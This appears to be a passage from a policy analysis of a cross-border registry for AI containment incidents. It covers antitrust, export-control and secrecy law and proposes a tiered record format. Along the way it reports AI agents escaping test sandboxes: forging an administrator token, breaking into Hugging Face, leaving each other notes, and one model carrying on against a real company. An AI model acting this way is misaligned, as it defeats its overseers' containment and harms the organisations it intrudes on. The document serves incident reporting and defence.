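A plaintiff who sued over a shared record of the fault in Irregular's test environments would struggle at the first step, showing harm to competition, because telling OpenAI and Google to close an internet connection does not raise a price or delay a product. The third step would matter more if the record also gave the model's release date, because the companies could have fixed the fault without that date.

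Rivals can break antitrust law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against 14 oil companies accused of exchanging detailed salary data. The court considered how recent and specific the data was and whether the public could see it. The most dangerous data to exchange is recent figures for individual companies that only rivals can see, because they let each company predict what the others will do.

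Sharing release plans is dangerous for the same reason. If Google learned privately that Anthropic's next model was three months late, it could postpone its own model or keep its prices up without making any agreement. Knowing the name of a faulty test environment wouldn't help it do either. But an incident record can easily contain both kinds of information. For example, a confidential record that gave the planned length of OpenAI's September training pause would have helped rivals guess the timing of its next release.

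Developers also cannot justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself makes AI dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers in 1978. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. A registry's members would not need this defence, since they would go on competing as before.

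### Article 101 in the EU

The EU's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. A concerted practice requires less than an agreement, and a single conversation can be enough. If one developer privately tells another its release plans and both stay in the market, EU courts presume that the listener took the information into account.

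Some exchanges, such as those about future prices, count as restrictions "by object", so the European Commission does not have to prove that they had any effect. For others it must examine the likely effect on the market. Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 lets companies defend any restriction if they can meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
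- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The agreement contains no restriction that it does not need.
- It leaves substantial competition in place.

A registry of technical faults might not restrict competition, in which case it would not need this defence. If it did restrict competition, the third condition would be the hardest to meet, because the registry would have to justify every field that revealed something about a company's business. Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and the Commission can fine them up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question, and a registry should do so before it opens.

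Europe's antitrust chief sees competition as a way to reduce AI risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This view is compatible with a registry that warns everyone, but much less compatible with an agreement to slow down.

### American guidance since 2014

Companies once had the same worry about cybersecurity. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some were hesitant to share threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. In a statement quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the agencies replied that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. Most of the information in a containment record is also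 technical and very different from such commercial information.

The agencies also issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, which included "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they were out of date, and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

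On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC invited comments until 24 April on new guidance and listed information sharing as a possible topic. Several research groups, including RAND, used their comments to ask for guidance on AI security. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and by early August they had issued nothing on AI. In November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI.

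New guidance would help, but it would bind only the agencies. Customers could still sue under federal antitrust law, where winners normally recover three times their losses, and states have their own antitrust laws. Congress therefore followed the 2014 statement with legislation.

### Does the 2015 Act cover a containment report?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same initials as the agency CISA but is separate from it. The Act exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes. The definition of an indicator covers information necessary to describe or identify any of the following, among other things:

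- a security vulnerability, which can lie in a process or procedure as well as in software;
- a method of defeating a security control;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

The Act defines a threat by the action and its possible effect on a computer system. It does not require a human attacker, so an AI agent's break-in probably counts. The flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in Artifactory and the traces they left at Hugging Face fit easily. Irregular's open connection probably fits as a fault in a procedure.

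Other parts of a containment record fit less well. Opus 4.7 decided to carry on after recognising that a target was real. A lawyer could call that decision an attribute of the threat, but a court might find that the explanation was not "necessary" to describe the threat. The unfinished visa applications are the weakest case, because Claude used a public form and did not have to defeat any control.

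Experts disagree about how far the Act reaches. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the Act's definitions cover much of what AI needs, though he still wants Congress to update them. Just Security's article argues that the Act doesn't cover the current risks. The disagreement may matter less for containment incidents than for distillation, the copying of a rival's model, because an agent breaking into a company's servers is a fairly ordinary cybersecurity incident, even if the attacker is unusual.

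The Act does not permit exchanges of some kinds of information, including prices, costs, customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning". A developer that put a release date in its report could not rely on the exemption for that part.

The Act has been unreliable since its original authority expired at the end of September 2025. It has lapsed several times, and Congress has revived it through short-term spending bills. One of these moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced another spending bill that would extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

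Both parties have supported a longer renewal, and banks, utilities and other industries want one lasting until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants the law to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is due to leave the chair in 2027. His expected successor, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

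Daniel has not seen much change in how existing members share information, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. A containment registry would be a new organisation, so it should write rules that would be lawful without the Act and treat the exemption as extra protection.

### Sharing facts and agreeing to slow down

In September 2026, the public argument about antitrust and AI was mainly about a proposal for developers to slow down together, rather than a shared incident registry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the proposal in an essay published on 12 September, and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

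On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have required, and that this reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

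Plaintiffs challenging a joint slowdown first have to prove that the companies agreed to it, and a few public posts welcoming a rival's idea may not be enough. If they prove an agreement, the companies will have a harder case to defend than members of a registry would, because a joint slowdown limits what customers can buy, and courts have long treated limits on output as a classic restraint of trade. Felstead considers a coordinated pause a hard case even when its purpose is safety.

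Sharing incident facts leaves each developer free to decide what to do. After a warning about Irregular's environments, OpenAI could close the connection, change supplier or carry on with closer monitoring. But the registry could still lead to an agreement to slow down, which is a separate proposal. It could safely send an urgent alert advising members to disconnect a faulty environment, but the members would be making such an agreement if they then promised one another that nobody would resume testing or release a model until all of them were ready.

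Most official objections were to the slowdown. On 15 September, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and said President Trump would set policy. Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation and dismissed the fears behind them as "a hoax". His administration later called the exemption request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

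These remarks give little indication of how the government would treat a registry. Another senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether the collaborations were a problem.

### What the Banks and Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July that would exempt some AI security work from antitrust law. News reports have described it as a narrow exemption for sharing information. The bill's text, Schiff and Banks' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes further and contains two exemptions:

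| | Sharing information | Coordinating a delay |
|---|---|---|
| What companies could do | Exchange information or assistance about a covered security risk | Agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI |
| Required purpose | Almost entirely to address the risk | Almost entirely to reduce the risk |
| Notice to the Justice Department | None | In writing, before the delay begins |
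| Use for a registry | Would protect most incident records | None needed |

The bill therefore combines an exemption that would cover sharing incident reports with one that would cover a joint slowdown, although a registry requires keeping the two proposals separate. A lawmaker who wanted developers to share reports but distrusted a joint slowdown could support the first exemption and remove the second. An earlier House amendment by Representative Bob Latta, a sponsor of the bill's House version, had the same two parts.

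The first exemption suits containment incidents fairly well. One risk it covers is that an AI system will substantially reduce its developer's or evaluator's ability to monitor, control or "contain" it, including during testing. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify. The visa applications might not, because it is harder to argue that they substantially reduced Anthropic's control.

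A developer that received a report could rely on the exemption only if it used the report for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. For example, it could pass a warning to the engineers who maintain its sandboxes but keep it from the staff who plan its products. The sponsors chose an affirmative defence, which means that a company that is sued must prove it acted in good faith and met the purpose test. The defence would improve the company's chance of winning, but the company might still have to pay for a long lawsuit.

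The bill has two gaps that matter for a registry. First, it excludes exchanges of price or cost information but does not repeat the 2015 Act's exclusion of customer lists and future competitive planning. The purpose test would probably rule out most exchanges of release dates, but a clear ban would be easier to follow. Second, the bill keeps notices about coordinated delays from the public but gives no such protection to incident reports that companies exchange. It would not settle the earlier problem of plaintiffs demanding a candid report in court.

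The bill's progress is uncertain. In September, an unnamed person told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A day later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described only an attempt to add it. Bloomberg considered any AI proposal unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

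### Whether developers need an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty stops useful conversations even when the law would allow them. An engineer who finds a fault may have to wait for a lawyer to review the facts before calling a rival, and may decide not to bother. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

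That is evidence of hesitation, but countering distillation could involve joint decisions about customers' accounts, which are riskier than a warning about a test environment. Much of the other evidence comes from AI companies and from people who want the law changed. Just Security's article, for instance, discloses that its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company could work on safety with Anthropic and Google without an antitrust exemption, and pointed to airlines as a precedent. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more safety work than the debate suggests.

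Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. If they thought existing law could handle that, they would presumably say the same about sharing technical facts. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

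Critics of large AI companies take that warning further. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Their concern applies most directly to a slowdown, which could protect the current leaders from one another. But a registry could also favour its founders if it charged high fees or withheld warnings from smaller developers. According to Just Security's article, no start-ups belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in August, and neither did SpaceXAI.

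A registry probably does not need a new antitrust exemption, because it can use existing procedures. For example, it could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. These letters often take months, which is too slow for an engineer with an urgent warning. But if the registry had fixed rules, the department would need to review the plan only once, before the registry opened.

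The registry's members could also register it under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That law requires courts to judge joint research, including the collection and exchange of research information, under the rule of reason, and it limits plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple that amount. Just Security's article argues that the procedure suits formal contracts better than quick calls between researchers, but a registry would have a formal contract. The law does not cover agreements to restrict output, which is another reason to keep any agreement to slow down out of the registry.

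### Safeguards for the registry

The registry's independent host should act as an intermediary. Only its staff would see the full record, and they would remove commercial details before warning other developers. Exchanges through an intermediary can still be unlawful. If the host passed one developer's release plans to another, a court could treat it as the centre of a conspiracy.

The report form should have fixed fields, with choices from a list wherever possible. Engineers under pressure tend to write down everything they know, including that a fix must be ready before next month's launch. The form should include an instruction to leave out release dates, prices, customers and spending plans. Engineers will still need some free text to explain what the agent did, but only the intermediary should see the original text.

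The registry should send technical warnings immediately but can publish statistics later. In 1996, the US antitrust agencies described a safety zone for surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none supplying more than 25 per cent of it. The agencies withdrew this policy in 2023, and it never applied to technical faults, but it remains a useful guide for commercially sensitive figures. A registry with four developers could not meet the five-provider minimum, and adding smaller developers would help only if no company supplied more than 25 per cent of the data behind any figure.

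Membership should be open to any developer or evaluator that accepts the rules, so that the founders cannot use the registry to shut out competitors. The registry could tell everyone that the environments supplied by Irregular had an open connection, but it should not organise an agreement to stop using Irregular, because that could amount to an illegal boycott. Each developer should decide for itself whether to keep a supplier.

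An antitrust lawyer should approve the form and the standard warnings before the registry opens, and attend meetings where members discuss incidents. If a lawyer had to approve every alert, a warning that should take a day could take a week. The intermediary could send alerts without further review if they used only approved fields, and refer anything unusual to the lawyer.

The table sorts five fields from an invented record by whether the registry could pass them to other developers.

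| Field | Sample entry | Verdict | Reason and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Test machines could reach the internet from January to July | Safe | Others can check for it, and it reveals nothing about future products. Send immediately. |
| How the agent got out | It forged an administrator token for a package service | Safe | Others can test the same control. Wait for a patch before sending details that attackers could use. |
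| Model involved | An unreleased model, with its scores on hacking tests | Risky | It shows how far a rival has progressed. Send only "unreleased model". |
| Number of test runs | 40,000 in October | Risky | It hints at the scale and timing of development. Publish a broad range after three months. |
| Effect on plans | Release moved from January to March | Barred | Rivals could adjust their own releases and prices. Do not collect it. |

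## Export control, state secrecy and reporting across borders

US export rules can restrict sending technical information across a border or to a foreign national, and almost any useful registry would do at least one of these. AISI is British, Moonshot is Chinese, and the American developers employ foreign engineers. An antitrust lawyer would let a registry tell other developers how an agent forged an administrator token once a patch existed, but an export lawyer would also ask who would receive that information.

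### When a report counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing technology abroad is an export. Showing it to a foreign national inside the US is a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. A registry in California would therefore have to know its analysts' nationalities before giving them a controlled file.

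Few containment records would contain anything on the control list. The most relevant entry covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take data, change it or run outside commands. According to BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), the control does not cover a description of an attacker's tactics, the name of a product that probably has a flaw, or a warning to the owner of a compromised network. It does not cover exploit code, but it can cover unpublished know-how for writing that code. The full transcript is therefore the riskiest part of a record, because an agent that spends 30 hours working out how to break into a company may write down how to do it step by step.

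BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology from the US Export Administration Regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, according to *Publicly Available*, guidance from the US national laboratory SLAC.

Under this exemption, a developer could post a file online without a licence even if it explained how an agent built a new exploit in enough detail to count as controlled technology. An engineer in Beijing could read it there, but the developer might need a licence to send that engineer the same file in confidence. The Traffic Light Protocol would not help, because every label except CLEAR restricts further sharing, and files with such restrictions do not qualify for the exemption. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer either to publish the file or not to share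 it at all, but publishing is the wrong choice while the flaw has no patch.

### The exceptions for security work

Security researchers faced the same problem a decade earlier. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and on technology with military uses, added intrusion software to its list in 2013. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) recounts what followed. The bureau proposed American rules in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Many warned that the rules were too broad, would require licences for legitimate work and could cripple research. Instead of amending its draft, the US went back to the other members, and in December 2017 the Arrangement published a revised text with two exclusions:

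- **Vulnerability disclosure** means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it.
- **Cyber incident response** means exchanging necessary information about an incident with people who have that responsibility, in order to address it.

The US adopted both in 2021, eight years after the original control. A developer can now privately explain an exploit to a foreign software company without a licence. OpenAI's July report to JFrog, which does much of its engineering in Israel, is the sort of disclosure the first exclusion covers. BIS lists product developers, security staff, emergency response teams and standards organisations as examples of those who may be responsible for repairs, so a registry that coordinated fixes would probably qualify too.

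The export rules are stricter about tools than about information. The two exclusions apply to technology even when the recipient is a foreign government. Software that delivers or controls intrusion software depends on a separate licence exception, which does not cover government bodies in countries such as China, even when they are responding to an incident. A registry should therefore accept descriptions but not working attack tools.

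Under that licence exception, an engineer from China who is in California can generally receive controlled cybersecurity technology unless he or she acts for a government, but the same engineer in Beijing would usually need to be responsible for repairs to receive it.

Neither exclusion clearly covers an agent's own behaviour. Opus 4.7's decision to carry on against a real company was not a product flaw, so explaining it to a rival is hardly vulnerability disclosure. The break-in was a cybersecurity incident, but the rival had no responsibility for cleaning it up, and BIS does not treat exchanges with people who have no such responsibility as incident response. A lawyer could answer that the rival would use the explanation to repair its own test environments, and BIS does accept some training meant to prevent incidents. Developers will rarely need this argument unless they attach the transcript,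 because an account of what an agent decided is not usually technology for developing intrusion software.

### Controls on models and their weights

The US no longer has a standing export control aimed at model weights. A rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally removed the weights control on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A registry does not need the weights, and an investigator could replay an incident on the developer's machines.

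The government can still control a particular model by letter. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown questions the order's legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the bureau regulate such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

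On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). So for two weeks, a foreign engineer at Anthropic would have needed a licence to replay an incident on Mythos 5. If the controls had stayed in place, AISI would have needed a licence too, to run its July test.

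The cause of the order may discourage reporting more than the order itself. Mayer Brown cites public reports that the order came after another American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. A developer that has seen such a warning lead to a worldwide shutdown will hesitate to tell the US government how well its own agent can hack. A safe harbour against fines and lawsuits would not remove that worry. The Commerce Department would also have to promise not to base an export control on a registry report alone, and it may well refuse.

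### What China requires and what happens to the reports

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces what happens to the software flaws that companies report to the Chinese state. Under rules in force since September 2021, companies doing business in China must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within 48 hours of discovering it. Researchers may not publish details before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that demonstrates the attack. The ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and the national response team, CNCERT/CC. A Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, is one of the team's partners with access to the reports.

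It is harder to establish what the intelligence service does with the reported flaws. Microsoft observed that Chinese hacking groups used more previously unknown flaws after the rules took effect, and called the rules a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that this rests on less than a year of data. Research from 2017 found signs that State Security had withheld serious flaws from publication in a separate database it runs so that hackers could use them. Private companies supply that database with at least 1,955 flaws a year, and Cary and Del Rosso think the service almost certainly evaluates them for use in attacks. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by a US congressional commission, states outright that State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The service's access to the flaws is well documented, and although its use of them is partly inferred, the evidence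 is strong enough that Western developers would take it seriously.

Chinese developers have a similar reason to distrust an American registry. US agencies also keep some software flaws secret for intelligence work after a review that generally favours disclosure, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. The NSA, which hacks foreign networks, is one of the three agencies that receive reports of control incidents under the October guidance.

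Since November 2025, China has also had national rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Network operators must report incidents above set thresholds to the authorities, usually within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. They must send a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident. These deadlines are much shorter than those in the American and European AI laws. But the thresholds depend on harm to networks, data or the public, so a harmless escape from a sandbox would probably fall below them, as it would in California.

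### What Moonshot could file abroad

Kimi K3 reached GitHub from an American tester's machines and did not attack anyone, so Moonshot could probably have explained the model's behaviour to a foreign registry without breaking any of these rules, although other reports would be harder to file.

| What Moonshot might report | Main Chinese rule | Could it tell a foreign registry? |
|---|---|---|
| Its model's behaviour in a public incident | None obvious | Probably |
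| A wrong setting in its own test environment | Incident rules, if the harm is serious enough | Probably, after reporting at home |
| An unpublished flaw in another company's product | 2021 vulnerability rules | No, but it could tell the product's maker |
| Transcripts stored in China | Data Security Law | Perhaps, but not a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval |
| A break-in at a Chinese government body | State secrets law | Almost certainly not |

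Recorded Future summarises the 2021 rules as a ban on disclosure to foreign entities, but the text allows disclosure to the product's maker. Relying on that exception can still be risky. In 2021 Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with the company because it had not reported the flaw to the ministry.

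Warnings sent into China are a bigger problem for a registry than reports sent out of it. Cary and Del Rosso read the 48-hour reporting duty as covering flaws in products a company uses as well as those it makes. If a registry had warned Moonshot in early July about an unpatched flaw in Artifactory, Moonshot might have had to pass the warning to the ministry. An American member with a business in China might have had to do the same, so excluding Chinese developers would not solve the problem. It isn't clear whether receiving a warning counts as discovering a flaw, but a registry can avoid the question by describing only the general kind of weakness until a patch is out.

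### What governments might keep secret

Some containment records would interest foreign intelligence services as well as rival developers. A record might reveal an unreleased model's hacking ability, an unpatched flaw in widely used software such as Artifactory, or, as in the Medicare case, a weak point in a government's systems.

A government can classify some information about incidents. In the US, the 2009 executive order on classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, including information about vulnerabilities in systems that matter to national security. A developer's own logs do not normally become secret just because they are sensitive. But officials can classify their analysis of the logs, and an incident on a classified network would be secret from the start. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment,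 though outsiders can rarely check whether they have complied.

A developer should file with the registry no later than it files with the government. If officials saw the report first, they could ask the company to withhold it from the registry, and a company with defence contracts would probably agree.

### How rival states share accident reports

Countries that distrust one another already share information about air crashes. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may each send a representative. The lead country should publish its final report within a year if possible. Under similar rules for AI agents, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare case, with American help. In the Kimi K3 case,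 American investigators could have asked China to send a representative who could get answers from Moonshot.

This system is weakest when a government considers the cause sensitive. After a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, American investigators took part in the investigation and helped recover data from the plane's recorders. Three years later, China had published no final report, and no other country could force it to. Its aviation regulator responded to a request for information by saying that disclosure might endanger national security and social stability.

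Nuclear incident reporting separates public severity ratings from technical detail. Each country rates its own events from 0 to 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale and can revise the rating later. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident 4 in March 2011 and raised it to 7 a month later. Fuller accounts of what went wrong at power plants go into a separate reporting system, open only to approved users in participating countries. An AI registry could likewise publish a provisional severity level within a day, before anyone understood the cause.

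States have also accepted a duty to warn their neighbours. In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report an accident whose radiation may cross a border, and both the US and the Soviet Union signed it. A similar treaty could require notice whenever an agent enters a system in another country. It would be harder to enforce, because neighbours can measure fallout, but the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusions.

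### A record with three tiers

A registry could split each record into a public entry, restricted technical detail and an annex for governments. The table shows this division for the takeover of OpenAI's package service and the attack on Hugging Face that followed.

| Tier | Readers | Contents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public entry | Anyone | A number, the category "agent took over a package service and reached the internet", a severity level and whether a fix exists | 6 July, with a higher severity level after 20 July |
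| Restricted detail | Engineers who run test environments at developers, evaluators and suppliers | The product, how agents forged the token, how they left each other notes and what to look for in logs | 27 July, when JFrog released its patches |
| Government annex | Governments with legal authority over the developer | The research model's hacking ability, and transcripts that show how agents built their exploits | When each government asks, or its law requires |

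The public entry works well. It names neither OpenAI nor Artifactory and contains no export-controlled information, so an engineer in Beijing could read it as soon as one in San Francisco. It would also have remained useful after the agents' second escape on 8 July, because its category described both escapes.

The restricted detail can also be shared, but three weeks later. By 27 July attackers could study JFrog's patches, so it would matter much less if a member passed the detail to a ministry. Most of the text describes tactics, which the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not control. For the rest, a developer could argue that the recipients were responsible for repairs. That argument is weaker when the recipients are rival developers than when the recipient is JFrog, so the registry should ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a written opinion before it opens.

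The annex causes the most trouble because more than one government has a claim to it. OpenAI is American, but it also had to answer to the EU's AI Office. Washington might consider the research model's hacking ability too sensitive to share with Brussels, while Brussels could demand the same information from OpenAI directly. In practice, each government would have its own annex. The registry should hold none of them, but its entry could record that an annex exists, which government has it and when officials must next review it. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned of data leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself, and a breach of the registry would not expose annexes stored elsewhere.

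Officials would be tempted to put too much in the annex. If they could move the description of a fault there, other developers might never learn what to check. The registry's rules should list the few fields that may go into an annex and require an expiry date for each. An incident's public number and category should stay online even if a government classifies everything else. For an incident on a secret network, even the category might reveal too much, so some incidents will never be reported to the registry.

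### One global registry or several linked ones

A single global registry would be better at recognising the same fault in different countries, since one team would apply one set of counting rules. But it would be subject to the laws of its host country. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could cut off every foreign reader of a registry in California overnight. Even if the order's legal basis were weak, the registry would probably have to comply before challenging it in court. Foreign developers would have as much reason to worry about a registry in Beijing. A neutral host such as Switzerland would reduce this risk, but American and Chinese companies would still have to obey their own countries' export and secrecy laws when they filed.

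Linked national registries could each follow local law and keep restricted files in their own countries. They would exchange public entries automatically and technical detail case by case. China's national response team already has incident-response agreements with at least 31 counterparts abroad, though Cary and Del Rosso could not identify the countries or find out what the agreements allow.

The main drawback of linking registries is that the same incident could be recorded more than once. AISI's July test involved American models, a British tester and an American website, so two registries might have given it different numbers. To avoid this, the first registry to receive a report could assign the number, and the others could attach their own information to it. Privacy law would also complicate the exchange. Pustozerova and colleagues note that reports must respect the EU's data protection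 rules, and they leave open how to handle agents that operate in several jurisdictions at once.

Linked registries are more realistic, mainly because no government has to trust another with its secrets. The US, the UK and the EU could start by sharing both public entries and restricted detail, while a Chinese registry could join to share only public entries. Relations between American and Chinese developers are poor, and Bloomberg has reported that the American companies share information with each other partly to stop Chinese rivals from copying their models. But sharing public entries requires little trust. If Moonshot reported in a public entry that agents were escaping through a common sandbox setting, OpenAI could check for the same setting that day, and neither company would have to show the other a transcript.
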